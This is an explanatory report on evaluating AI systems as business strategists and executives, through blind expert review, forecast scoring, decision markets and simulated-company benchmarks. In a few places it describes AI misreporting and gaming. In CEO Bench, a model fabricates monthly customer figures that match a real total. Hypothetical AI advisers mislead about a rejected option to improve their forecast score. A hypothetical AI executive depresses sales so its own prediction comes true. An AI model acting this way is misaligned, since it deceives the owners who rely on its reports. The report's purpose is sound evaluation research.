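In a malpractice case, a court asks whether the doctor gave the care that a competent colleague would have given in the same circumstances. Under England's 1957 *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. Since the *Bolitho* case in 1997, a judge can reject that opinion if it doesn't withstand logical analysis.

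This kind of standard sets a minimum without ranking the doctors who meet it. It would suit an AI's routine decisions about inventory or refunds, where most experienced managers agree on what is unacceptable. It is much weaker for strategy, because medical standards are based partly on clinical trials, and there are few trials of corporate strategies.

Medical reviewers also often know the result, because a bad result usually prompts the review. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney gave anaesthetists case histories that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists were about 30 percentage points less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent. Professional training evidently doesn't remove outcome bias, so hiding the result is safer than asking reviewers to ignore it.

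### Business plans by entrepreneurs and by GPT-3.5

Csaszar and colleagues used blind review to compare AI strategies with human ones. They took ten applications to a European start-up accelerator, which had accepted five and rejected five. For each, they gave GPT-3.5 the entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan, including the solution, the market and how to reach customers. Then 250 people with investment experience each rated one randomly chosen, unlabelled version of each plan.

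The AI's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, and reviewers were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator. The whole advantage came from the rejected applications, where the AI's versions scored 0.29 higher. The AI's versions scored no better or worse than the accepted applications.

The 2,500 ratings make the result precise for these ten problems, but ten is a small sample of the problems businesses might face. The entrepreneurs had also done part of the AI's job by finding a problem worth solving. Csaszar and colleagues corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans so that mistakes wouldn't count against them, but this would not make an awkward argument read as smoothly as the AI's.

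In one test, GPT-3.5 reviewed 138 plans from a start-up competition, each of which three to five investors had also judged. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' average. On a related measure of agreement, the AI scored 0.51 with the investors, while individual investors scored only 0.25 with each other. McCombs School of Business' *Need a Business Plan?* also reports this difference.

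That comparison favors the AI because it sets an average of several investors against single investors, and averages contain less noise. By the formula above, two panels of four investors would agree at about 0.57. GPT-3.5 therefore agreed with a panel slightly less than a second panel would have, which is still impressive for a model from 2022. Agreement was strongest on a plan's finances, at 0.57, and weakest on innovation, at 0.21. An AI reviewer may therefore be a reasonable substitute for investors in assessing a plan's finances, but a poor one in judging whether the idea is new.

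*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared how several AI models and human experts ranked two sets of 60 business models. A single AI evaluation was often inconsistent or biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations, across different AI models, prompts and assigned roles, tended to resemble the experts'. Combining evaluations removes errors that differ from one to the next, but not a bias that every AI model shares, such as one toward fashionable plans.

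### GDPval and the quality of finished work

The largest blind comparison of AI and professional work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average, and some took weeks. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by the AI and a professional, spending over an hour on each comparison. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of cases. OpenAI has since reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

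Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If they had chosen between the two options at random, they would have agreed half the time, so 71% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The blinding was also imperfect, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged. Experts may have recognised OpenAI's models by their dashes, Claude by its use of the first person and Grok by its tendency to mention its own name.

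Presentation affected the ratings. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and prompting it to check its work and layout raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Professionals are right to care about a garbled slide, but this part of the score doesn't measure whether a recommendation is sound.

GDPval tasks also specify exactly what to produce and include the files needed. An executive has to notice that a report is needed, and a high GDPval score isn't evidence that a model can do this. Patwardhan and colleagues list the fully specified tasks among the benchmark's limitations, and found that models did worse when the instructions left out some of the context.

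### Models as chief executives with conflicting advisers

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions more directly. In 13 scenarios, a model acting as chief executive had to move money between a company's divisions. It saw the company's finances, its past decisions and the views of four advisers responsible for finance, technology, operations and marketing. The five models were small or fairly old, and each was tested once on every scenario.

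In one scenario, a company with enough cash for 8.2 months had a division in a fast-growing market. The head of marketing wanted to move 20% to 25% of the company's resources, while the head of finance warned that a large shift could alarm lenders. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the head of marketing, moved 21% and scored 54 out of 100. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85. Nemotron-9B moved 6%, which the grader considered too timid, and scored 61.

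Dai and colleagues conclude that models that engage more deeply with conflicting advice tend to choose more cautious plans. Their evidence is mixed. GPT-OSS and Gemma scored highest for weighing the advisers' views, and they moved less money than Qwen-Plus and Nemotron in a scenario where a favoured division's market had shrunk by 35%. But in a scenario with a cash-poor company, they moved about twice as much as those two. GPT-OSS and Gemma also had the two highest scores for boldness, which measures whether the size of a move suits the company's situation. With five models and one run per scenario, the trade-off is at most a hypothesis.

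The ranking is also uncertain. Dai and colleagues put Gemma first, with 73.9. But averaging the scores they publish for each scenario puts GPT-OSS first, with 74.3, and Gemma second, with 73.5, and moves Claude from fourth to last.

Grading followed fixed rules, so two graders could never disagree. But the rules reflect one set of opinions, applied 65 times. For each scenario, the designers chose how much money a good chief executive would move, and they set a heavier penalty for moving too little than for moving too much. They based this partly on a McKinsey study of 1,600 firms, in which those that moved more money between divisions created more value. Companies with good opportunities have more reason to move money, so the study doesn't establish what caused the gains. If moving money didn't cause them, some of what Dai and colleagues graded as excessive caution, the most common fault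 they found, may have been good judgement.

### Reviewers who agree and are wrong

Reviewers can agree closely because they share a false belief. The only way to find out is to compare their ratings with later results over many decisions, and few studies have done so. In *Predicting entrepreneurial success is hard* (2019), David McKenzie and Dario Sansone followed entrants in a Nigerian business plan competition for three years. The judges' scores did not correlate with the businesses' survival, employment, sales or profits. A few facts about the owners and their industries predicted slightly more. The competition had screened out weaker applicants, which made the remaining ones harder to tell apart, but an owner choosing between two serious strategies also has to compare options that are hard to tell apart.

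Csaszar and colleagues offer some evidence that investors' ratings contain information, because plans from entrepreneurs the accelerator had accepted scored more than half a standard deviation higher than plans from those it had rejected. But the accelerator's staff had also been judging applications, so this is agreement between two groups of reviewers. Harsh Ketkar, a co-author of the study, told McCombs that the AI was better at predicting which plan would succeed. That would be much more important than agreement with investors, but the 0.52 correlation can't support it because it compares the AI's scores with the investors' scores, not with how the businesses did.

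Reviewers can also miss errors in work that looks professional. *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) tested six models on 40 finance and operations tasks inside a fictional mattress-and-sleep company with over 1,100 files. When monthly customer figures didn't exist, one model invented a smooth series that added up to the correct annual total. A reviewer who checked only the total would have approved it. A good review takes a lot of time because the reviewer needs to trace important numbers back to the source files.

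AI graders could reduce the cost, but they also introduce errors. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, yet Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute. An average agreement rate can hide a consistent bias towards one kind of work. Weichsel, whose company, Turing, sells such tests, reports that AI judges confidently flagged defects that weren't there because they couldn't process all the material at once. Some of the experts' own reference answers also failed the scoring criteria written for them. An AI grader may also give higher scores to work by its own model family, so it is sensible to use graders from several developers and have people recheck a random sample. If a company trains its AI manager to score well with a particular grader, it needs a different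 one to evaluate the result.

The hardest case for any reviewer is a good idea that they don't understand. Closing a café at weekends to supply offices may look foolish to people who have only run ordinary cafés, and a panel of 12 such people would reject the idea more reliably than one would. This problem will grow as AI systems overtake their reviewers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Mathematicians can check an answer they could never have found, but nobody can check a strategy that way before trying it.

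An evaluator can look at the spread of ratings as well as the average, because a plan that divides experts deserves more attention than one they all find mediocre. Reviewers can also write down what would have to be true for the plan to work. The café's plan, for example, might depend on 30 nearby offices ordering lunch every week, which the owner could check by asking them.

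## Scoring forecasts when only one option is tried

Asking nearby offices whether they would order lunch tests one of the predictions behind the café's plan. A strategist makes few large decisions, but each depends on many such predictions, most of which can be checked within months. If the strategist gives a probability for each prediction in advance, an evaluator can start judging the strategist long before the plan has made or lost much money.

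The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring experts' forecasts in the 1980s. He had noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which raised the question of what made them experts (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are *calibrated* if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for their other probabilities. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which has AI models predict the course of a computer strategy game, describes an example of bad calibration. In the most distant forecasts, the model gave each treasury only a 10% chance of ending up below a particular level, but about half of them did.

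Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but can't help a café decide when to put tables outside. The *Brier score* also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. If p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

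A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. In this invented example, two advisers make forecasts about the café's plan to supply offices.

| Event within six months | Cautious adviser | Bold adviser | Happened? | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 offices order every week | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 and 0.01 |
| A large law firm signs a contract | 60% | 90% | No | 0.36 and 0.81 |
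| Delivery costs stay under $3 an order | 80% | 100% | Yes | 0.04 and 0 |
| A rival starts delivering | 20% | 0% | No | 0.04 and 0 |
| Most weekend regulars come on weekdays instead | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 and 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | **0.124** | **0.166** | | |

The bold adviser was closer on four of the five events but lost because of one confident mistake. If the law firm had signed, the bold adviser would have won, 0.006 to 0.084, so five forecasts are far too few to choose between the two advisers.

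Real comparisons can also depend on very few events. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a score of 0.086 for its forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket. Both scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. About two-fifths of the gap came from Iowa, where the forecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%.

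The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.25 from reporting 90%. Scoring by distance without squaring would reward exaggeration, because the same forecaster would expect an error of 0.42 from honestly reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

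### AI forecasters and the best humans

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people. ForecastBench compares them with *superforecasters*, people who did outstandingly well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and predicted that AI systems would catch up in November. Several had caught up by July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions often involve one-off events.

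The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions that the two sides didn't share. The forecasting site Metaculus compares humans and bots directly. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that luck could easily produce (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so a company can't assume that every AI forecaster is good enough.

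The leading systems also have elaborate harnesses. Cassi's breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems of this kind.

A business's own questions may be harder for an AI to forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that some models copied the market prices they were given, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. No market exists for a café's lunch orders, so an AI that relies on copying would do worse there. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but an owner can check by scoring the AI on the café's own questions.

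### Forecasts about the rejected option

Advice usually comes as a pair of forecasts, such as "if you supply offices, sales will rise, and if you stay open at weekends, they will fall". The business owner picks one option, so only the forecast about that option can be scored. An adviser can therefore exaggerate the dangers of the rejected option without hurting its record.

A proper scoring rule can reward bad advice. Suppose an AI believes that supplying offices has a 60% chance of making a profit and that selling furniture has a 10% chance. If it reports both honestly, the owner supplies offices, and the AI expects a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it claims that supplying offices has only a 5% chance, the owner sells furniture and very likely loses money. The AI then expects a score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is better because lower Brier scores indicate more accurate forecasts.

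An honest forecast can also mislead. Alexander's example is the question of whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win the next election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helps them win, even if their policies do no harm. Similarly, an AI may correctly predict low sales in any month when the café cuts its prices, because the manager cuts them only when trade is bad.

Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. One possible remedy is to have the AI forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the decision. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

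Lee and colleagues found a way to see how both options turn out in Freeciv, a game in which civilisations compete. They copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and let the computer play on from each version. So far they have tried only two such changes, which they call demonstrations. Even the ordinary forecasts in the game were hard. Nine models, most of them from 2025, averaged a Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns. The second score is slightly worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%.

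### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which traders forecast the results of each option. In Overcoming Bias' *My Best Idea*, he ranks them first among his ideas for expected impact. In *Futarchy*, an interview with Hanania, he gives the example of a company deciding whether to fire its chief executive. Traders buy and sell shares in one market on the condition that the executive stays, and in another on the condition that the executive leaves. If the shares trade at $50 in the first market and $55 in the second, traders expect the company to be worth 10% more if the executive leaves. Once the board decides, the organiser cancels all trades in the market for the rejected option. A company could run the same pair of markets on whether to replace its AI manager.

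The prices can still reflect what a decision reveals as well as what it causes. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a bias that arises when traders set prices before learning information that may sway the decision. If the board is likely to fire the executive only after a scandal, the "fired" shares will be cheap because firing would mean there had been a scandal, even if firing the executive would help.

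Cancelling trades on the option not chosen can also reward experts for lying. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two programmers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, so an honest expert could earn money only by correcting the forecast for A. But the manager would still hire B, and the market on A would be cancelled. If the expert raises A to 70% and also lowers B to 65%, the manager hires A. The expert is then paid for improving the forecast for A, and the false forecast for B is never tested because B isn't hired.

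In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can prevent this if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. An expert's payment can't depend on the truth about an option that has no chance of being tried.

In Chen and colleagues' remedy, the manager gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the payment by the chosen option's probability. Off-policy evaluation uses the same inverse-probability weighting.

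Suppose the manager pays $10,000 times the improvement in the Brier score. Raising A's figure from 60% to 70% then earns the expert $100 on average if A is hired, because (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. Lowering B's from 80% to 65% loses the expert $225 on average if B is hired. The table shows what the expert expects to earn in total.

| The manager's rule | Honest report | Lie about B |
|---|---|---|
| Always hire the favourite | $0 | $100 |
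| Hire the favourite with a 90% chance, pay as usual | $10 | $67.50 |
| Hire the favourite with a 90% chance, divide the payment by the chance | $100 | −$125 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, because the lie makes B the less likely hire and the manager then catches it only one time in ten. Under the last rule, the penalty for being caught is ten times as large, so the expert's average pay is the same as if the manager could hire both programmers and score both forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and those less likely to be graded count for more.

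### Why a board would resist

In the example, randomising does little harm, lowering the chance of finishing on time from 80% to 79%. But a board that expects a merger to lose $500 million would have to leave some chance of going ahead anyway. A 1% chance would cost $5 million on average, and if the draw selected the merger, the directors would have to explain to shareholders why they had knowingly made the worse choice. They would be tempted to ignore the draw, and experts who expected that would have no reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues describe hiring the slower programmer on purpose as "simply not credible behavior".

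The payments become more extreme as the manager becomes less likely to choose the bad option. When the manager hires A, the honest expert's unweighted payment is $700 if A finishes on time and −$1,300 if A is late. With a 10% chance of hiring A, these payments become $7,000 and −$13,000. With a 1% chance, they become $70,000 and −$130,000.

A decision-maker can avoid choosing at random, but each way of doing so has a drawback. Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can often get a single expert to recommend the best option honestly. For example, an adviser who receives 1% of the profit does best by recommending the option it expects to earn the most. But the owner then has no trustworthy forecasts for the alternatives and has to judge the adviser by profits, which depend partly on luck.

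*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking experts to forecast something the manager will observe whichever option is chosen. For instance, both programmers could do a short trial task, and the experts could forecast the results. This works only if the trial is a good guide to the real project.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that a decision maker can learn the best option from two or more forecasters, without choosing at random, if the forecasters are scored so that one's gain is another's loss. A company can easily consult several AI models, but models that make the same error would not correct each other.

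An AI adviser has no use for the money, but the incentive to mislead still arises if a developer trains the model on its forecast scores or a company keeps whichever adviser scores best. An adviser may also care about the decision itself, and Chen and colleagues' remedy doesn't address that problem. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of an expert who misreports demand to steer research money towards her own division. An AI asked whether a company should hand more work to AI may have a similar bias.

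### What forecast scores miss

Forecast scores cover only the questions someone has asked. If nobody thinks of supplying offices, the score won't reflect that omission. Good Judgment reports that in its trials, AI systems wrote ambiguous questions and assumed data that didn't exist. It also notes that ForecastBench doesn't measure how well forecasters update as news arrives. Timely updates matter because a warning about a supplier is far more useful before the café signs the contract than after. Forecast scores also don't measure persuasion or execution, since a sales forecast can be accurate even if the owner ignores it or the sandwiches aren't delivered.

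An executive can also make its own forecasts come true. An AI that has given a 95% chance that the café's monthly sales will stay below $20,000 can hold sales down by closing early in the last week. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) analyses a market with this problem, where two traders can each influence the event they are betting on. For an AI executive, the simplest safeguard is to score it only on events outside its control, such as a competitor's prices, and to have another system forecast the café's sales. Its score then leaves out many of the predictions that matter most to the business.

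Accurate forecasts can still lead to bad decisions, because a decision depends on which side of a threshold the probability falls. Suppose an extra sandwich order costs $200 and brings in $500 if a street festival goes ahead, so the order is worth placing when the chance is above 40%. If the true chance is 45%, an adviser who says 35% has an expected Brier score just 0.01 worse than if they had given the true chance, but the owner skips a good order. If the true chance is 60%, an adviser who says 90% scores 0.09 worse, but the owner still rightly places the order.

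Direct evidence that better forecasters make better decisions is scarce. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* quotes a 2007 statement by Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars, who argued that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making", but they were expressing a hope. Even forecasting skill carries over only partly from one setting to another. Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 across 30 models between scores in Freeciv and scores on ForecastBench's real-world data questions. The link between forecasting and running a business could well be weaker, since running a business also requires skills that forecast scores don't measure. Researchers could measure this link by having the same models forecast a company's results and manage copies of that company in a simulation.

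## Simulated companies as tests

A simulated company can go through the same year twice under different managers. The evaluator picks a random seed, which fixes events such as the weather and suppliers' delays, then runs the simulation once with the AI in charge, giving Y(1), and once with the baseline, giving Y(0), and subtracts one result from the other. In a real company, only one of these results would exist.

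Using the same seeds also removes much of the luck from the comparison. Suppose an AI earns $120,000, $60,000 and $90,000 in three simulated markets, and a fixed rule earns $100,000, $45,000 and $70,000 in the same three. Profits vary by tens of thousands of dollars from one market to the next, but the AI's lead stays between $15,000 and $20,000.

Shared seeds work only if the managers' decisions don't disturb the random events. If a single stream of random numbers determines both deliveries and the weather, one extra order in March uses up a number and changes the weather on every later day. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) avoids this by giving each part of its simulated software company its own stream. The seed doesn't control the AI model, which may decide differently when it faces the same market again, so an evaluator also needs repeated runs.

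### One vending machine for a year

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The agent looks for wholesalers online, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The machine's site costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would use up its $500 in 250 days. It therefore couldn't win, although it would have won the real-money contest.

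In mid-November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2, which recognised the test, came 12th. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. The table includes the spread Andon Labs published in September for some of the other models.

| Model | Average final balance | Published spread |
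|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |

The statistical significance of these gaps depends on whether the spread is the standard deviation of single runs or the standard error of the five-run average. In the first case, GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about four standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. In the second, it is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. If Gemini 4 Carbon's results vary about as much as Astra's, its lead over Astra is below that threshold in both cases.

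The balances also leave out the cost of running the models. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with the smaller GPT-6 Sol, according to Andon Labs. Subtracting the fees cuts Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

An average can hide occasional disasters. In the original Vending-Bench of 2025, Petersson found that even models that usually made a profit would, in some runs, misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or fall into a loop of irrelevant messages from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the model's context window filled up. An owner with one machine might reasonably prefer a model with a lower average that never fails this way.

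### A software company with hidden customers

In CEO-Bench, by Chen and colleagues at Princeton, an AI agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. An unrelated test from Turing, also called CEO-Bench, uses a fictional mattress company.

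The agent writes programs that query the company's database and call 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, start research projects and negotiate with large customers. At the start of each simulated week the harness clears the agent's history, so the agent retains only what it has written in a memory file.

Customers belong to 26 groups. For each customer, the simulation draws the highest price they would pay and the quality they require at each price below it. Customers subscribe if a plan seems good enough for its price, and they cancel on a billing day if none still does. The agent never sees these price limits and quality requirements, and has to infer them from sales, cancellations, complaints and simulated social media posts. A competitor also keeps raising customers' expectations.

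The evaluators know the hidden numbers, so they can check how much the agent discovered. For example, each group responds best to one advertising channel, and an agent guessing at random would put 20% of its spending there. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 put a larger share there, while three of the weakest models put a smaller one. In a real company nobody knows which channel is best, so nobody could grade an executive on finding it.

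Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each for the mid-2026 version. The table shows some of the results.

| Manager | Cash after its best run | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15,756,408 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 of 3 |
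| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0 | 3 of 3 |

Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than they started with, and the fixed rule beat them all. The rule kept prices constant, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted computing capacity to recent use.

Ranking models by their best run favours erratic ones. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, its average is $3.8 million, which is still more than ten times what Qwen had after its best run. But three runs are too few to estimate the risk of bankruptcy with any precision, since two bankruptcies in three are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

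### Replacing one company out of eight

An agent that wins customers may be taking them from other firms, and a test with one company can't show what happens to those firms. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight companies in the same market for 500 days. Each starts with $500,000 in cash and $16,000 of inventory. Once a week, its agent can change prices, inventory levels and budgets, start research projects, or expand or shrink capacity.

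Customers choose among all the companies' products or buy nothing. The probability that a customer picks offer i is

P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / (exp(v₀) + sum of exp(v) over all offers)

where vᵢ is the attractiveness of the offer, which depends on price, quality, service and advertising, and v₀ is the attractiveness of buying nothing. If there are two offers, and both are exactly as attractive as buying nothing, each option gets a third of the customers. If one company then raises its attractiveness by 1, its share rises to 58% and the other two shares fall to 21%. Half of its new sales come from its rival and half from people who would have bought nothing.

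The candidates for the eight places are eight AI models and a fixed rule. Yan and colleagues ran nine line-ups, each leaving out one candidate, and repeated them under three seeds, which makes 27 markets. To measure the effect of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, they compare the market that contains all eight models with one in which the rule takes Sol's seat. They call this *matched replacement*. The seed, the other seven models and their seats stay the same. Seats matter because each has its own random events and the program processes the companies in a fixed order. The rivals can react, so a model that cuts its prices when it competes with Sol may not cut them when it competes with the rule.

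A company's score, S, is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the $516,000 it began with. For a model B and a rival A,

private gain of B = S(B) − S(rule in B's seat)

effect of B on A = S(A, with B in the market) − S(A, with the rule in B's seat)

effect on the market = private gain of B + sum of B's effects on its seven rivals

GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $132,000 more than the rule did in the same seat, but its seven rivals together earned $221,000 less than they had against the rule, leaving the eight companies about $90,000 worse off in total. GPT-6 Astra gained slightly less, $116,000, but its rivals earned $350,000 more, so the group was $467,000 better off. On these figures, a company choosing a model for itself would prefer Sol, while an investor who owned all eight companies would prefer Astra.

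The table shows each model's results in thousands of dollars. The average score covers all 24 markets in which the model took part, while the other columns compare only the full line-up with the replacement.

| Model | Average score | Private gain | Effect on seven rivals | Effect on the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | +132 | −221 | −90 |
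| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| Fixed rule | −47 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | +14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | −53 | +109 | +56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | −55 | −518 | −573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

Astra's rivals gained because they cut their spending, not because Astra left them more customers. On average, their revenue was lower than in the markets where they faced the rule, but their spending fell by even more. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for instance, spent less on innovation under every seed when Astra was present. With Sol in the market, rivals' revenue fell by more than their spending did. Yan and colleagues treat these explanations as hypotheses because they haven't yet run experiments that change one reaction at a time.

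The "market" here means the eight companies, not their customers. All three full markets lost money overall, so Astra's $467,000 is a smaller loss, not a profit. Sol's rivals may have lost money partly because they cut prices, which would have been good for buyers, but the scores don't count that benefit.

### Which effects happen again

Eight models make 56 ordered pairs, such as the effect of GPT-5.6 Sol on Claude Sonnet 5. Yan and colleagues had five estimates for each pair, one from each of the three seeds and two from repeating seed 11. They looked for pairs whose average effect was larger than the standard deviation of the five estimates, and found four:

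- GPT-6 Astra raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by an average of $170,000.
- GPT-6 Astra raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by $104,000.
- GPT-5.6 Sol lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by $135,000.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro lowered Doubao Seed 1.8's by $91,000.

Four passing pairs is about what chance would produce. If no model affected any other, and the estimates were independent and followed a bell curve, around five of the 56 pairs would pass. The estimates aren't independent, so five is only a rough guide, but it gives little reason to believe that the effect in any particular pair is real. The largest average effect over the three seeds was a $346,000 gain for DeepSeek V4 Pro when Qwen was present, but that pair didn't pass. In one repeat of seed 11, Qwen's presence cost DeepSeek V4 Pro $100,000 instead.

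Effects on all seven rivals together are somewhat more informative. Adding up the published pairwise figures gives these totals, in thousands of dollars:

| Model | Seed 11 | Seed 11, first repeat | Seed 11, second repeat | Seed 29 | Seed 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +366 | −168 | +313 | +519 | +167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −333 | −347 | −320 | +197 | −528 |

Rivals did better with Astra than with Sol in all five comparisons, by roughly $180,000 to $700,000, though neither model consistently raised or lowered its rivals' results. A t-test of this difference on the three original seeds gives a p-value of 0.045. That is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears if the two models were singled out because they contrast so well.

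A model's measured effect on its rivals also depends on the baseline. At seed 11, Yan and colleagues also replaced each model with a company that never changed its initial settings. Averaged over the three runs at that seed, Astra's rivals earned $170,000 more than they did against the rule, but $152,000 less than they did against the idle company. So Astra helped its rivals only in comparison with the rule, which would have hurt them more. Sol lowered its rivals' earnings by more than $330,000 against either baseline. Across all 56 pairs, the effect kept the same sign under both baselines in 33 cases, compared with about 28 expected by chance.

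### What a fixed rule shows

If a simple rule earns money without forecasting or reacting to rivals, then making a profit in that market required no great skill. The rule in CEO Arena keeps the initial prices, holds stock targets constant and spends $175 a day on advertising, development, reliability and support. Its average score was better than those of five of the eight models, so market conditions alone cannot explain those five models' losses.

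The designers found their simple rules by trying many of them in the simulation, so the results don't show that such a rule would beat an AI in a real company. Yan and colleagues tested 24 versions in three markets each, which adds up to nearly a century of simulated trading. The best version made $72,000 on average and the worst lost $137,000. Chen and colleagues also searched for the version of their rule that did best. A real shop owner would have to choose a fixed rule without this practice and might well pick a bad one. A fairer contest would let the models practise in as many markets, or have someone write the rule without access to the simulation.

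To guard against choosing a rule that was merely lucky, Yan and colleagues tried the winner under three new seeds, where it averaged $79,000. But all its competitors in these trials were other fixed rules. Among AI agents, the same rule lost $47,000 on average, even though eight companies instead of nine shared the same demand. How well a rule performs can depend heavily on its rivals, which limits what beating it shows about a model.

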